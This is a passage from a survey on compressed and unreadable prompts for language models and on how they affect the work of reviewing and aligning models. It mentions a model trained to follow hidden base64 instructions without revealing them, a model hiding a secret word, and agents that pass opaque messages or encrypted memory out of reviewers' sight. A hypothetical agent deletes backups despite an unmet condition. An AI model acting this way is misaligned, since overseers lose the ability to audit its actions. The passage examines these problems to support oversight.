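Questions about a passage test whether particular facts survive compression. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts*, trained a small Qwen model to compress passages for a frozen Llama-3-8B. They had noticed that each memory vector in an earlier compressor gradually specialised in one stretch of the text. They built in this specialisation with an attention mask that lets each vector draw only on its own block of text and on the vectors before it.

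The table gives averages over four sets of questions. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, and exact match requires the two answers to be the same.

| What Llama received with the question | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 66.29 | 50.29 |
| Vectors, 4 tokens to 1 | 63.95 | 51.84 |
| Vectors, 16 to 1 | 52.01 | 39.80 |
| Vectors, 64 to 1 | 39.72 | 29.00 |
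| Nothing | 19.79 | 9.94 |

At 16 to 1, the same compressor without the block mask scored 48.80 on F1, so the mask accounts for about three points.

At 4-to-1 compression, exact match is slightly higher with the vectors than with the passage. On Natural Questions, one of the four sets, F1 is also higher, at 71.82 compared with 64.64. The vectors can't contain more facts about the passage than the passage does. But Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the compressor on questions with short answers, so its vectors probably also make Llama answer briefly, which raises both scores. If so, the vectors steer how Llama answers as well as carry content, and the table understates how many facts they lose.

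Li, Su and Collier (2024), in *500xCompressor*, compressed texts by factors of 6 to 480, at the extreme into a single token. They passed on the encoder's keys and values, the lists of numbers that attention uses in every layer, instead of its final output vectors. They report that the keys and values preserve information much better at high ratios.

A later comparison only partly supports this. *FlexComp* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained both kinds of compressor for the small model Llama-3.2-1B. With a separate compressor for each ratio, keys and values had a higher F1 score than the autoencoder's output vectors at 15 to 1 (49.13 versus 44.70), but a lower one at 510 to 1 (34.57 versus 36.87). When one compressor handled all the ratios, keys and values scored higher at every ratio.

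FlexComp trains one compressor to work at several compression ratios. It splits a text into chunks of 510 tokens and turns each chunk into 34, 10 or 1 vectors, choosing the number at random for each training example. Its best results used the encoder from *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025), which drops the recitation objective because that objective makes an encoder preserve every token regardless of importance. With Llama-3.1-8B, F1 on question sets used in training was 68.11 with 34 vectors per chunk, 61.97 with 10 and 51.29 with 1. On six other question sets, F1 was 53.99, 47.36 and 38.68, respectively.

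A small added network can also choose how many vectors to use for each input. Using it lowered F1 on the first group of question sets by only 0.4 points, and Zhao and colleagues report an average compression of 183 to 1. That figure is the mean of the chunks' individual ratios, so the chunks compressed 510 to 1 dominate it. The system used an average of 14.2 vectors per chunk, a reduction of about 36 to 1.

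More vectors sometimes made the answers worse. Of the questions from the training question sets that Llama-3.2-1B could answer with at least one setting, it got about 7% completely wrong with 34 vectors but not with 1. One passage states that Rob Reiner played Mike Stivic in a television series and that Sally Struthers played Stivic's wife. When asked who played Stivic, the model answered correctly with one vector but said "Sally Struthers" with 34.

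Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single vector keeps the gist and drops misleading details. But Reiner's role is well known, so the model may have answered from its training once the vector no longer supplied another name. Asking the same questions with no passage would show how often the model can answer from training alone.

### What disappears first

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, analyse compression with rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that relates the size of a compressed record to the errors it causes. If a memory holds B bits and the model must use it to answer question Q, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

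(H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ N

H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer Y once the question is known, and N is the number of possible answers. If the answer is one of 1,024 equally likely codes (10 bits of uncertainty) and the memory holds 4 bits, the model must be wrong at least half the time, since (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 0.5.

A single answer rarely needs more than a few dozen bits, so this limit hardly matters for a vector that can supply thousands. But most encoders process the document before anyone asks a question. If a document lists 100 such 10-bit codes, an encoder given the question could keep only 10 bits, but without the question it must keep all 1,000 to be sure of answering. Colaco and Lahjouji equate the extra bits needed with the uncertainty about which question will come, which here is only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That is far too low, since the actual difference is 990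 bits.

*Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A program computes many vectors in advance, then uses the question to choose which ones to give the reader. This saves space in the prompt, but it can't restore a detail that is missing from all the vectors.

The encoders in these studies don't use the full capacity of their vectors, even when they compress text without knowing the question. Kuratov and colleagues found that ordinary prose took about 3 bits per token. At that rate, one of FlexComp's 510-token chunks should need about 1,600 bits, a third of what Kuratov and colleagues fitted into one vector for the same Llama model. Yet accuracy fell sharply when FlexComp used one vector per chunk. The encoder's skill and the frozen reader's ability to answer from the vectors seem to limit accuracy well before capacity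 does.

The first details to disappear are mostly those that the rest of the text doesn't help to predict. In the early experiments, these included exact labels and unfamiliar strings. Colaco and Lahjouji describe a study of gist compression that found almost no loss on questions about long documents but systematic failures on artificial tests of recall. The study called one of these failures "lost if surprise". People often consult a document for surprising details, such as a name, a date or an exception to a rule.

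Links between facts also seem easy to lose in compression. Questions in HotpotQA, one of the datasets Liu and colleagues used, require combining facts from different places. At 64 to 1 compression, the vectors kept 14% of the F1 improvement that the full passages gave, compared with 40% on SQuAD, where the answer usually lies in one place. Fine-tuning the compressor on SQuAD may explain part of the gap.

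Mild compression need not cause losses like these. Xu, Harvill and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Sequences in the Latent Embedding Space*, merged each group of four neighbouring embeddings into one and fine-tuned a small Qwen model to read the result. On tree diagrams written as text, where every space can matter, the model judged whether one name was directly above another with 98.46% accuracy, compared with 99.98% for the full text. Unlike the frozen readers, this model was trained on millions of compressed examples.

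### Why the vectors usually fit only one model

A compressed vector has no meaning apart from the network that reads it. Some models can't use each other's vectors because their embeddings differ in length. Llama-3.2-1B's embeddings have 2,048 numbers, while Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096. Even when the lengths match, the same numbers will generally mean something different in another model, because each model develops its own arrangement of embeddings during training. Keys and values are tied even more closely to one model, because they include separate numbers for each of its layers.

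Training also does nothing to make the vectors usable by other models, because it optimizes them only for the model that will read them. Kuratov and colleagues found scattered vectors for a single text, which suggests that even one model has no standard way to encode a text.

The model that writes the vectors can be different from the one that reads them. Liu and colleagues used a Qwen model to write vectors for Llama, with an added layer to convert between the two. This worked because they trained the Qwen model on the errors Llama made when using those vectors. Writing vectors for another model would normally require new training.

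Changing the model can make a whole collection of stored vectors or keys and values useless. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) lists this dependence on the model version among the drawbacks of preparing such states in advance. An operator who updates the model would have to compute them again from the original documents, and so can't safely delete the originals. Shorthand made of real tokens avoids this problem, since any model with a suitable vocabulary can process it and has been trained on similar text.

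## Whether human comprehension is a fair standard

Whether humans can read a prompt does not reliably indicate what information it carries for a model. Kuratov and colleagues recovered 1,568 tokens of an old book from a single vector that no human can read. Batorski and colleagues' search produced an archivist story that anyone can read, and it raised a model's score on school maths although nothing in it concerns maths.

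The other kinds of prompt fall between these extremes. Model-written shorthand and scrambled facts keep many recognisable words, evil twins keep a few, and pruned examples keep fragments in their original order. Soft prompts are numbers, and the words nearest to them can be arbitrary. One can still seriously argue that a string has no meaning if no person can understand it.

### The argument for the human standard

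The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models learn from text that people wrote.
2. What a model can use in a prompt is therefore what such text expresses.
3. A string that no person can interpret expresses nothing.
4. So if such a string changes a model's output, the effect is an accident.

Some evidence fits this well. Searched strings almost always failed on a network with untrained weights, so their effects depend on what the model learned from text. Many of the tokens that mattered most were ordinary words, such as "Cuando" in the twin about atomic weapons.

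Language models do broadly learn from human text, but that doesn't account for every prompt that works. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts can control networks that were never trained on text. Models that use compressed vectors do learn from text, but the vectors store it in a code that training creates and no person has ever written in.

The weak point in the second premise is the inference marked by "therefore". Training rewards a model for using anything that helps it predict, whether or not a writer meant to express it. The people who wrote SNLI's sentence pairs did not intend the word "outside" to indicate the answer, but soft prompts trained on those pairs picked up the cue.

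### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide the best-known evidence that a network can learn from patterns people don't notice. A program can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a classifier labels it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked whether such alterations only disrupt the network or add a pattern that is actually associated with cats.

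They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful when

E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that it points towards the right label on average. It is robust if it remains useful after an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only predictive accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

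To isolate the faint patterns, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph until an existing classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. The labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these photographs still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the originals.

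In a harder version, every image in a class received the same wrong label. A network that learned only from the visible objects would have got almost everything wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right. Ilyas and colleagues call the problem a "human phenomenon" because the patterns count as invisible only by a human standard of which images look alike.

Critics accepted the result but disputed what it means. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made alterations that fooled one network while ten others still classified the photographs correctly. The alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but fooled newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard alterations fooled new networks 52.1% of the time. A new network trained on the altered photographs with shifted labels learned nothing about the true classes. It classified 2.5% of ordinary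 photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% after training on standard alterations. Some alterations contain real patterns and others exploit the flaws of a single network, depending on the search method.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the original experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. A network can learn to classify ordinary photographs even if every label in its training set is wrong and the training photographs are unaltered. If an existing classifier produced the wrong labels, they may pass on some of what it learned.

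Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the faint patterns are useful for anything besides labelling. They made one set of images that kept only the robust features of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and another that kept only the non-robust features. When they trained networks to predict labels, the robust images gave 88.0% of the accuracy that natural photographs did, and the non-robust images gave 64.5%. They also trained networks to remove noise from images, then measured how well a simple classifier could label photographs using what those networks had learned. The figures were 86.1% for the robust images and 14.1% for the non-robust images.

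Li and colleagues conclude that the faint patterns are shortcuts for one kind of training. Even so, a network can use patterns that people overlook, which undermines the second premise. Their result also means that success at one task is weak evidence of content.

These experiments are only loosely comparable to most prompt experiments, because they trained new networks instead of using a frozen one. Duan and colleagues came closest to them by fine-tuning on scrambled instructions, but did not include a control with shuffled words.

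### Ciphers, unknown languages and notation

The third premise, that a string no person can interpret expresses nothing, conflicts with some familiar examples. Nobody in modern times could read the Linear B tablets of Bronze Age Greece until 1952, but they recorded livestock and grain all along. An encrypted message also has content before anyone breaks the code. Most people can't understand a page of tensor calculus, though it has a precise meaning to a physicist.

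A defender of the human standard can reply that people wrote all these texts by rules that others could learn. On this view, a string expresses something only if some person could interpret it with the right key or training. BabelTele passes this test. The court judgment uses lawyers' symbols, and some of its Chinese terms come with explanations, such as "borrow qual" after the phrase for using another firm's licence. Zhu and colleagues compare the shorthand to telegrams, mathematical notation and code.

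But this weaker premise no longer supports the everyday test, because an ordinary reader's failure to understand a prompt doesn't show that no key exists. The premise also fails for compressed vectors. A language model can recover a whole text from 4,096 numbers, even though no person devised the code and presumably nobody could learn to read it by studying the numbers.

One could say that a person can interpret the vector by running the model and using it as a kind of dictionary. In that case, people can interpret anything a model can decode, and the human standard is the same as the model's.

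Model comprehension is an imperfect standard too, because a model can miss information that a person could recover. Ge and colleagues shifted every token in a text by one place in the vocabulary list. A person with the list could reverse the shift by hand, but their encoder and model could not.

Content can also exist without an author. Tree rings record dry years because the weather determined their width. Similarly, Duan and colleagues' search put information about a sentence into each string, although no one decided what the string should mean.

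The word "accident" in the conclusion has two senses. The token "Cuando" is an accident in the sense that nobody chose it. An effect can also be an accident in the sense that it depends on a coincidence in one network, in which case it should disappear in others. Some of Batorski and colleagues' prompts roughly fit this second sense, since they lost much of their benefit on other models, but most evil twins also worked on Gemini Pro.

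### Whether a string that works must mean something

The opposite argument is that if a string makes a model respond correctly, the model must be getting something from the string, and whatever it gets is what the string means to it.

The usual objection is that an unreadable prompt may work like a key, which opens a lock without describing it. A locksmith can measure a key and work out the height of every pin in the lock, but the lock can only turn in response to the key's shape. A written description of the pins would also let someone cut a new key or predict which other keys would fail.

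Some prompts do seem to work like keys. Shi and colleagues' rows of slashes raised scores by shifting values inside the network, and Rakotonirina and colleagues cite earlier research in which strings found by search triggered passages that a model had memorised. A short string can then produce a long, accurate text without containing any of it. Evidence that a prompt carries content therefore has to come from a use that the search did not select for.

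This question was central to a 2022 dispute over DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. DALL-E 2 was bad at drawing words, so the captions in its images were often gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked it for an image of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the gibberish from the image as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They proposed that the model had a hidden vocabulary.

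They also put "eating" between the bird phrase and a longer phrase for bugs, and some of the resulting images showed birds eating bugs. When they asked for different artistic styles, the bird phrase still produced flying things, though these were sometimes insects. The phrase for bugs was less reliable, producing bugs or pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest.

Sankaran (2022), in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests*, reports the objections of Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst. When Hilton added "3d render" to the phrase for bugs, the images showed sea-related things instead. He thought most of the results looked like random noise, but accepted that the bird phrase was more than that. Daras replied with another example, "tiboer", from an image of two men talking about soccer. As a prompt, it gave sports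 in about four images out of ten.

A result of four out of ten means little without a baseline. Daras and Dimakis acknowledge that they needed a lot of experimentation to find reliable phrases, and an image generator produces an image for any prompt. If someone tries enough gibberish, some of it will produce images that fit the original caption. The study lacks a control that takes gibberish phrases not chosen for their results and counts how often each one produces the same kind of object.

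The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* offers a more ordinary explanation for the birds. "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a family of birds, and the model cuts unfamiliar words into pieces that may also occur in such names. Daras and Dimakis suspected that the component that turns captions into numbers places the phrase close to "bird". If either explanation is right, the phrase carried a little content, which an ornithologist might have guessed. But there was poor evidence that the words keep their meanings when combined, as a language would require.

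### Which human

The ornithologist would have an advantage over most readers, so the human standard depends on who is reading and with what help. Zhu and colleagues' students had no key and no practice. A standard readability formula also rates BabelTele as hard to read, classing 80% of its words as difficult, compared with 36% in the original passages. But the formula measures familiarity with everyday English, so it would also score algebra or a page of Finnish poorly.

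A dictionary would probably help a person read the shorthand and some of the foreign fragments in the scrambled facts, but not soft prompts or compressed vectors.

Showing readers the output makes the task easier still. When Rakotonirina and colleagues marked the important tokens in strings whose continuations they had seen, at least three of the four annotators agreed on about 90% of a shared sample, and the tokens they chose tended to be hard to replace. But people are good at finding connections once they know the answer. One could test for this by pairing some strings with the wrong continuation and seeing whether readers find "important" tokens just as easily.

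Experiments with images show that people's agreement with a classifier depends heavily on how many labels they can choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can anticipate how a classifier will label nonsense patterns. A later paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, tabulates the results. When people chose between two labels, they agreed with the classifier on 74% of the patterns, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they chose among 48 labels, agreement fell to 10%, compared with 2% by chance.

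Both results are well above chance, but in the second test people disagreed with the classifier on nine in ten patterns. *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019) reports that agreement can range from well below to well above chance, depending on choices such as which labels people are offered.

People may also respond to alterations they don't notice. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) found that subtle changes designed to confuse classifiers also have a small but systematic effect on human judgements.

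A comparable test for evil twins would show outsiders a nonsense string and ask them to pick the original prompt from four readable ones. If the original were about star formation, it would be easy to pick out from prompts about cooking, but much harder to pick out from other prompts about stars.

Even if people scored well, they could interpret a string in one way while the model used it in another. The words nearest to Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts could be read as a line of C++ code, but the prompts made the model rate film reviews.

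### Testing the model instead

Testing what the model can do with a prompt is more direct than asking whether a person can understand it. Five tests are useful, but each can mislead if used alone.

The most natural test is to ask the model to translate the prompt back into plain words. A model can fail this test and still use the content. The model given the multiplication vectors, for example, used them but failed the test when asked about the vectors alone. A model can also appear to pass by inventing details, as GPT-4 did when it added fruits to a compressed maths problem.

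Another test is to ask the model questions that weren't used to create the prompt. This works well for prompts that replace a document. For prompts that improve performance on a whole task, the test shows only that the improvement is general, and even the archivist story passes it.

A test that changes one part of the prompt and checks whether the answer changes to match is harder to pass by luck. Rakotonirina and colleagues found a string in which replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the model's answer from Arizona to Canada. With another string, which contained the word "mushrooms", the model described the colour of "the mushroom". When they replaced "mushrooms" with "face", it described the colour of "the face".

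If a prompt that humans cannot read also works on another model, that is evidence that its effect isn't a quirk of one network. Failure to transfer isn't evidence that the prompt lacks information, just as a French speaker's failure to understand Korean doesn't show that Korean is meaningless. Compressed vectors, for example, fail on other models because those models use different codes.

The last test is whether the prompt supplies facts that the model lacked. This is the most convincing test for documents, but it doesn't suit prompts that only describe a task. In the table, "untested" means the main studies of that kind of prompt report no such test.

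| Kind of prompt | Translates back | Works on new questions | Changing a part changes the answer to match | Works on other models | Supplies facts the model lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written shorthand | Partly, with details lost | Yes | Untested | Yes | Untested |
| Pruned examples | Untested | Yes, within the task | Untested | Yes, for maths prompts | Unclear, for arbitrary labels |
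| Imitations of an ordinary prompt | Untested | Untested | Sometimes | Often | Untested |
| Scrambled facts | Word for word in over half of cases | Yes | Untested | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated system prompts | Untested | Yes, within the task | Untested | Poorly | Untested |
| Soft prompts | Partly | Yes, within the task | Untested | Poorly | Untested |
| Compressed vectors | Yes | Yes, with losses | Untested | Not without new training | Yes |

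The shorthand has no "yes" in the last column because Zhu and colleagues did not ask their questions without the text.

The column on changing a part is nearly empty, although the experiments would be easy to run. In the scrambled starfish problem, changing 14 to 15 should change the answer from 49 to 50. In the story that made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A, rewriting the cave so that only the third breath is visible would test whether the model switches to option C. If it kept choosing A, the story would seem to work more as a fixed trigger for that answer than as an instruction.

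### Features, separate processing or ordinary processing

Researchers who study strings found by search disagree about what their results mean. Duan and colleagues call the strings "features, not bugs", a phrase they take from Ilyas and colleagues. Their best evidence is that strings found with two small models also work on GPT-4o and other models, so a flaw in one network can't be the explanation.

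They also converted a network's intermediate states into words as it processed scrambled problems. In one string, "sold" comes before "Brandon", but in the converted states "brandon" comes first, as in the original sentence. This suggests the network partly restores the order, though a few chosen examples can't show how often. The main weakness of their position is that the strings contain so many of the original words.

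Kervadec and colleagues argue that models process nonsense strings through a separate pathway. They cite the low overlap in internal activity between nonsense strings and human prompts, and they also report that overlap predicts agreement only when both prompts are of the same kind. For pairs of human prompts in OPT-1.3b, overlap correlated at 0.60 with how often the two prompts gave the same answer. For a human prompt paired with a nonsense string, the correlation was 0.13, and in a smaller model it was 0.01. The two kinds of prompt can evidently produce the same answer through different activity. However, overlap between the two kinds was generally low, which leaves less variation in which to find a correlation.

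Rakotonirina and colleagues argue that models process unreadable strings in the ordinary way, and that the processing only looks opaque. Their main evidence is that deletion, replacement and shuffling affect English prompts much as they affect the strings. The strings also contain traces of normal word order. Among neighbouring tokens that also occur next to each other in the training data, in either order, 60.5% were in the more common order. The researchers suggest that models may use a simplified version of language in which not every word has a role in the grammar. If so, models would also process fluent prompts this way, but it would be harder to notice.

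These positions conflict less than they seem to. Duan and colleagues make a claim about what a string contains, while the other two positions concern how the network processes it. A string could contain a fact and still produce unusual internal activity, as compressed vectors presumably do.

The researchers also studied strings that had to do different things. Duan and colleagues' strings had to contain most of the facts in a sentence, Kervadec and colleagues' needed to contain only a hint about the kind of answer, and Rakotonirina and colleagues' had to produce only one short continuation. Nakkiran found that the method used to search for an alteration to an image determines whether the alteration contains a real pattern, and the same is probably true of strings.

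Running all three searches on one model with the same invented facts would test this. If the search method is what matters, only the strings that had to reproduce whole sentences should let the model answer new questions about the facts. Recording the network's activity at the same time would show whether strings that contain facts also produce activity closer to what English produces.

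## How unreadable prompts affect the checking and alignment of models

Much everyday alignment work, which means getting a model to do what people want, happens in prompts. An airline might use a system prompt to instruct its chatbot never to promise a refund. If the chatbot promises one anyway, an engineer can read the prompt to see whether the rule is missing, ambiguous or contradicted by another line. Nobody can do this with a prompt that humans cannot read, even if the model nearly always behaves well with it.

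### When readable wording misleads

An engineer who reads a prompt to find out why a model misbehaved is treating the wording as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

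They also imagine a program that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights appear only when the model is right, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

Readable prompts can mislead in the same way. A sensible instruction is easier to mistake for an explanation of how a model works than Batorski and colleagues' archivist story, which nobody would think explains how a model does maths. Webson and Pavlick found that T0++ did equally well with a proper instruction and with a question about grammar. Anyone who saw only the proper instruction and the good score would have thought the model was following the instruction.

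Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They describe a test that erases the parts of the input an explanation identifies as important and checks whether the decision changes. The airline could delete the refund rule and count how many more refunds the chatbot promises. If the number stays the same, something else was limiting the refunds, perhaps the chatbot's training. A readable prompt may therefore give the wrong reason for a model's behavior, but a reviewer can test its specific claims.

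### What a reviewer can no longer check

A bank might sort complaints by urgency using a model prompted with a nonsense string that a search program found. The bank can measure how often the results match its staff's decisions. But a reviewer can't tell from the string whether it makes the model favour complaints written in fluent English, a bias that would have raised the score if the staff shared it. The bank also can't edit a single rule in the string. It could add a readable line that makes every fraud report urgent, but it wouldn't know whether the string counteracts that line.

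Compressed memory makes it harder to find the cause of an agent's mistake. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete some old backups once a colleague, Maria, has checked the new copy. Hours later the agent deletes them, although Maria hasn't checked it. Either the agent ignored the condition or its memory had lost it. Developers would need to change the model in the first case and the compression in the second, but a reviewer who can't read the memory can't tell which one occurred.

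According to Gou, merging memories into summaries risks losing details and conditions. Agents also compress the same memory repeatedly. Colaco and Lahjouji report that researchers almost never measure the effect of this, and predict that errors will grow faster than the number of compression rounds if the agent can't recover the discarded text.

When agents exchange messages that a reviewer cannot read, the reviewer loses track of who asked for what. If one agent searches the web and another makes purchases, a reviewer of a bad purchase will want to know which agent proposed it, whether the purchasing agent received the spending limit, and whether a sentence from a web page turned into an instruction. Zhu and colleagues warn that converting text into their BabelTele shorthand may change its effects in unexpected ways, which could compromise safety in critical uses.

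### How products store compacted context

Conversations with agents often become too long for a model to take in. AI companies therefore offer compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with something shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how much of the shorter version developers can read.

When a conversation passes a length the developer sets, OpenAI's server produces an encrypted item that carries the earlier context forward. OpenAI's guide describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Some readable text can remain beside it, such as the user's request for a web page for a dog petting cafe in OpenAI's sample output.

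The forum post *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quotes an earlier version of the documentation, which says that user messages stay unchanged. The encrypted item replaces the model's replies, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, which a reviewer would most need to find out what an agent did.

The item is unreadable because it is encrypted, unlike BabelTele or a soft prompt. The guide sometimes calls the item a summary, so it may well contain ordinary English. OpenAI can presumably read it, since its servers have to decrypt it for the model, but developers can't.

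The item can also hold definitions of tools that a developer added during the conversation, so the compacted context alone may not show what the agent can do. Developers have little control over what the item keeps. OpenAI has deprecated custom instructions for compaction and warns that using them with its newest models can make the system drop later reasoning.

Anthropic's system is easier to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, Claude writes a summary once the conversation reaches a set length (150,000 tokens by default), and the server returns it in a labelled block. The default instruction is to include "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Anthropic's *Compaction overview* adds that developers can replace this instruction, keep recent turns word for word or use their own summariser. Someone who compared the summary with the original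 could notice that Maria's check was missing.

A readable summary may still leave out something that the model received. In July 2026, benbrandt's *Session Compaction* proposed an addition to the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs through which people use them. The proposal notes that some agents provide a readable summary, while others only signal that compaction has started or finished, or return an encrypted result. It would let agents show users a summary, but without hidden instructions or anything else that users couldn't otherwise see. A user could then read an accurate summary and never learn about an instruction that shaped the agent's next step. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the summary would be plausible but only partly faithful.

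The same choice affects safety testing. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, can either summarise a long test itself or leave compaction to the model's provider. Testers who leave it to OpenAI presumably get the encrypted item in their records.

### Keeping the original and translating back

The simplest remedy is to keep the original text. Compression reduces how much text a model has to process, but storing the original takes little disk space, since a million tokens of English take up about four megabytes. Colaco and Lahjouji conclude from their survey that, at the same memory budget, methods that can retrieve discarded text do better than methods that can't, so keeping the original can help the agent as well as the reviewer. OpenAI's guide suggests that developers speed up requests by dropping everything before the latest compaction item. Developers who do this need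 to save the dropped text elsewhere.

A person can read the original to see what went into the compressed version, but can't tell from it which information survived. Keeping several versions also makes deletion harder. If a customer asks a company to erase their data, the company has to find every summary or vector made from it, and it can't search a vector for the customer's name. Gou lists verifiable deletion as one of the difficulties of long-term memory.

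A reviewer can check whether a compressed prompt has kept its meaning by having a second model expand it into plain English and comparing the result with the original. Suppose the agent's memory reads "del bkup, Maria chk copy". One model might expand this to "delete the backups after Maria checks the copy" and another to "Maria has checked the copy, so delete the backups". The disagreement would show that the shorthand no longer makes clear whether the deletion must wait for Maria's check. Agreement is weaker evidence that the meaning was kept, because both models may have picked the more likely reading. It is better to use a model that didn't write the shorthand, since the one that did may fill in the intended meaning even where the shorthand omits it.

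Translations can also omit or invent details in fluent English, as GPT-4 did when it added three fruits to a compressed maths problem. A reviewer who has the original text can catch these errors. Nonsense strings found by search often have no original text, so the reviewer can only give the model the translation instead and check whether it produces similar output. Even a close match may not mean the translation is accurate, because prompts with different meanings can produce the same output.

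Only OpenAI's models can translate its encrypted item. The guide's sample code compacts a request to plan a trip to Kyoto, then prompts the model for the trip's destination. Developers can check other details the same way, but only those they think to ask about.

### Testing behaviour

Behaviour tests work with any prompt, and readable prompts need them too, since their wording can mislead. Their main weakness is rare failures. If a prompt makes a model misbehave in one conversation out of 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random test conversations all go well is

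(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

The tests would therefore miss the problem about nine times out of ten. A reviewer who can read the prompt can do much better by looking for risky lines and writing tests for them, which isn't possible with a nonsense string. For example, if the airline's prompt makes an exception for bereaved passengers, the reviewer can test a hundred conversations about funerals.

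### Models that describe another model's activations

Reviewers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state as it processes each token. A model produces activations whether its input is English, gibberish or vectors, so in principle this approach works for every kind of prompt.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. They run the model under study on a prompt and copy an activation v from a middle layer. They then give a question to the oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, with a placeholder token in front. At the placeholder, they add the copied activation to the oracle's own internal state h:

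h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations of any size have a similar influence. The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting the tokens just before or after the copied activations.

One test of the oracle comes close to checking an unreadable prompt. A Llama model received extra instructions in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model had learned to follow such instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In another test, a model gave hints about a secret word that it would never say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best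 earlier method.

Accuracy was also low for facts that a model had learned in training. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 people, then gave them prompts containing only a person's name. Oracles for three open models got about 14% of the facts right, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly. An oracle is therefore most useful when a model won't answer or its answer can't be trusted. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles often guess wrongly without indicating uncertainty.

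*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an activation oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. This shortcut would probably help less with a nonsense string, because someone would still have to explain the reconstructed nonsense. Accuracy on ordinary text may therefore overstate how well oracles would do with unreadable prompts.

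Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no questions. One model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding, which the researchers score as

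1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over many cases. A score of 1 means the rebuilding is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average activation. The method scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

This reward doesn't require readable English. In some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising, much as prompt searches end in nonsense. The researchers prevented this by first training the describing model on ordinary summaries, then penalising it for drifting from that style. Paraphrasing the later descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so those descriptions probably don't rely on a hidden code.

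The descriptions were useful but often wrong in their details. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during training. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the describing model to answer questions, simple changes of wording shifted its scores by up to 10% in either direction.

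Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful rebuilding shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is true. One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results supports this argument. Deleting false claims related to the text hurt the rebuilding more than deleting unrelated false claims did. The second model could presumably still infer from the wrong Korean source that the text was about Korean history.

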